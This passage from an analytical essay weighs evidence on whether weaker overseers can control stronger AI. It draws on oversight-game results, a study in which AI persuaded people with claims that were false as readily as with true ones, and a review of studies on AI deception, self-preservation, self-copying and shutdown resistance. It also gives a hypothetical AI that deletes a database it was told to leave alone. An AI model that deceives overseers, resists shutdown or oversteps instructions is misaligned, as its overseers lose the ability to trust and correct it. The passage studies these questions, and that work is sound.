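These figures assume that oversight happens in several steps where that helps. The overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which checks a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

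Whether extra steps help depends on whom the game favours. In a game where each general point is worth one task point and sides of equal general ability are evenly matched, a single step across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed about 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24). If the game instead gives overseers a 400-point head start, a single step is an even contest and succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the overseer is effectively 200 points ahead in each, so each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed about 58% of the time.

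The estimates need some caution. The most and least able models in the experiments were only 274 points apart, so Engels and colleagues had to extend their fitted lines to reach a gap of 400, assuming that the task ratings would not level off. They also tested only single steps and calculated the results for several steps in a row. The 51.7% in Debate is hardly better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

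The individual games don't all support the gap version either. In Debate and Wargames, overseers did better as their general ratings rose, while their opponents' task ratings stayed almost flat. Over the range tested, the overseer's own ability mattered much more than how far the opponent's ability exceeded it. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more from general ability than the overseers did. A claim about gaps therefore has to specify the task, because the same gap can matter a lot in one task and very little in another.

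The design is still one of the best available for testing the gap version, because it measures general ability on an interval scale, independently of who wins the oversight game. Chatbot ratings probably track ability to some extent, since language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The main weakness is that winning these games is only a small part of control. An overseer who catches a hidden flaw has prevented one unwanted result, but may be unable to get the program she wants. Chin and colleagues' definition of control also requires an agent to achieve its goals reliably, and none of the four success rates would meet that requirement.

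### Persuading strangers by text

An agent can also get its way by changing what others want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person arguing for that position, and then rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to.

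Ordinary members of the public shifted participants' ratings by 4.7 points on average, compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic. Winners of a persuasion tournament shifted them by 7.2 points, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems shifted them by about 13. After the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, they reached 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be chance.

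The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages of human length at human speed. It normally wrote almost 300 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, which was about 37 normally and 12 under these limits.

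Who ranks higher therefore depends on what one holds fixed, as in the exam with and without a calculator. The AI achieves more than the debaters when both have equal time, but not when their messages are also equally long.

The AI influenced participants but did not control them, since more than half of those who had opposed a position still did not support it after talking to the AI. The other 48% did support it, compared with 24–34% of opponents who talked to a person. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

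Another experiment, in which participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, gave similar results. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The study didn't measure how intelligent the AI or the participants were. The researchers chose the AI's aims, so any control would have belonged partly to them, as a company controls its employees through software that assigns their work. The results are more useful for what they suggest about oversight. Participants were almost no more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. An overseer who relies on an AI system's own account of its work may have the same trouble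 detecting false claims.

The findings also cover only volunteers who typed messages to strangers. A colleague they had trusted for years might have done better than any of the persuaders, and the AI might have been less persuasive in a face-to-face conversation.

### Why most incidents don't test the claim

Reports of AI systems that deceive their testers or resist being switched off look like more direct evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They looked for eight properties that could help a system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings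 were likely to hold outside the experiment.

Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a verdict on the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of loss of control. Six of the eight properties got the same verdict. The evidence on whether models can copy themselves was contradictory, and the evidence on whether they understand their own situation tended to suggest that they don't. No study got the highest mark for applicability outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, because doing so would be irresponsible. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

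The review assesses experiments rather than incidents in everyday use, and it didn't score whether studies measured the difference in ability between a system and its overseers. Reports of incidents usually don't include that information. Suppose a company tells an AI system to leave a database alone and the system deletes it. The company has failed to control the system on that occasion, but if the system is less intelligent than the employees in charge of it, the more intelligent side has failed to control the less intelligent one, as when a dog runs away from its owner. Such a case is no evidence that less intelligent agents can't control more intelligent ones.

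Even when a system is clearly more intelligent than its overseers, a count of incidents leaves out the cases that went well, as the list of deposed child monarchs does. A newer, more capable model can cause more incidents than an old one and still fail less often, if people use it much more. If it does fail more often, that might be because the company has given it more passwords and less supervision. To test the gap version, a researcher would have to give models of different ability the same access and overseers, and record how many tasks went as intended.

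Some studies in the review come close to such a comparison. One put 16 models from different developers into scenarios where they faced being shut down. A researcher could check whether the models with higher scores on a broad set of tests resisted more often. In another, scores on a test of how well models understand their own situation correlated moderately with scores on a test of general knowledge. Uuk and colleagues see this as a possible flaw, because the first test may partly measure general ability. The correlation is useful in itself for the gap version, though it concerns a capacity that might help a system escape control and doesn't show that any system escaped.

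Incident reports also leave out the cases that matter most for the rarity version, because nobody files a report when a model does what it was asked. If someone asks a language model for a poem and gets one, and would have got a recipe if she had asked for that, the model's behaviour follows her goals over that range of requests. If the model is also more intelligent than she is on some agreed set of tests, this is one of a great many examples of the less intelligent agent in control. A defender of the rarity version can argue that writing poems on request is too narrow a range of behaviour to count, or that the model isn't really more intelligent than she is. But if it isn't more intelligent, its failures to obey her don't support the claim either.
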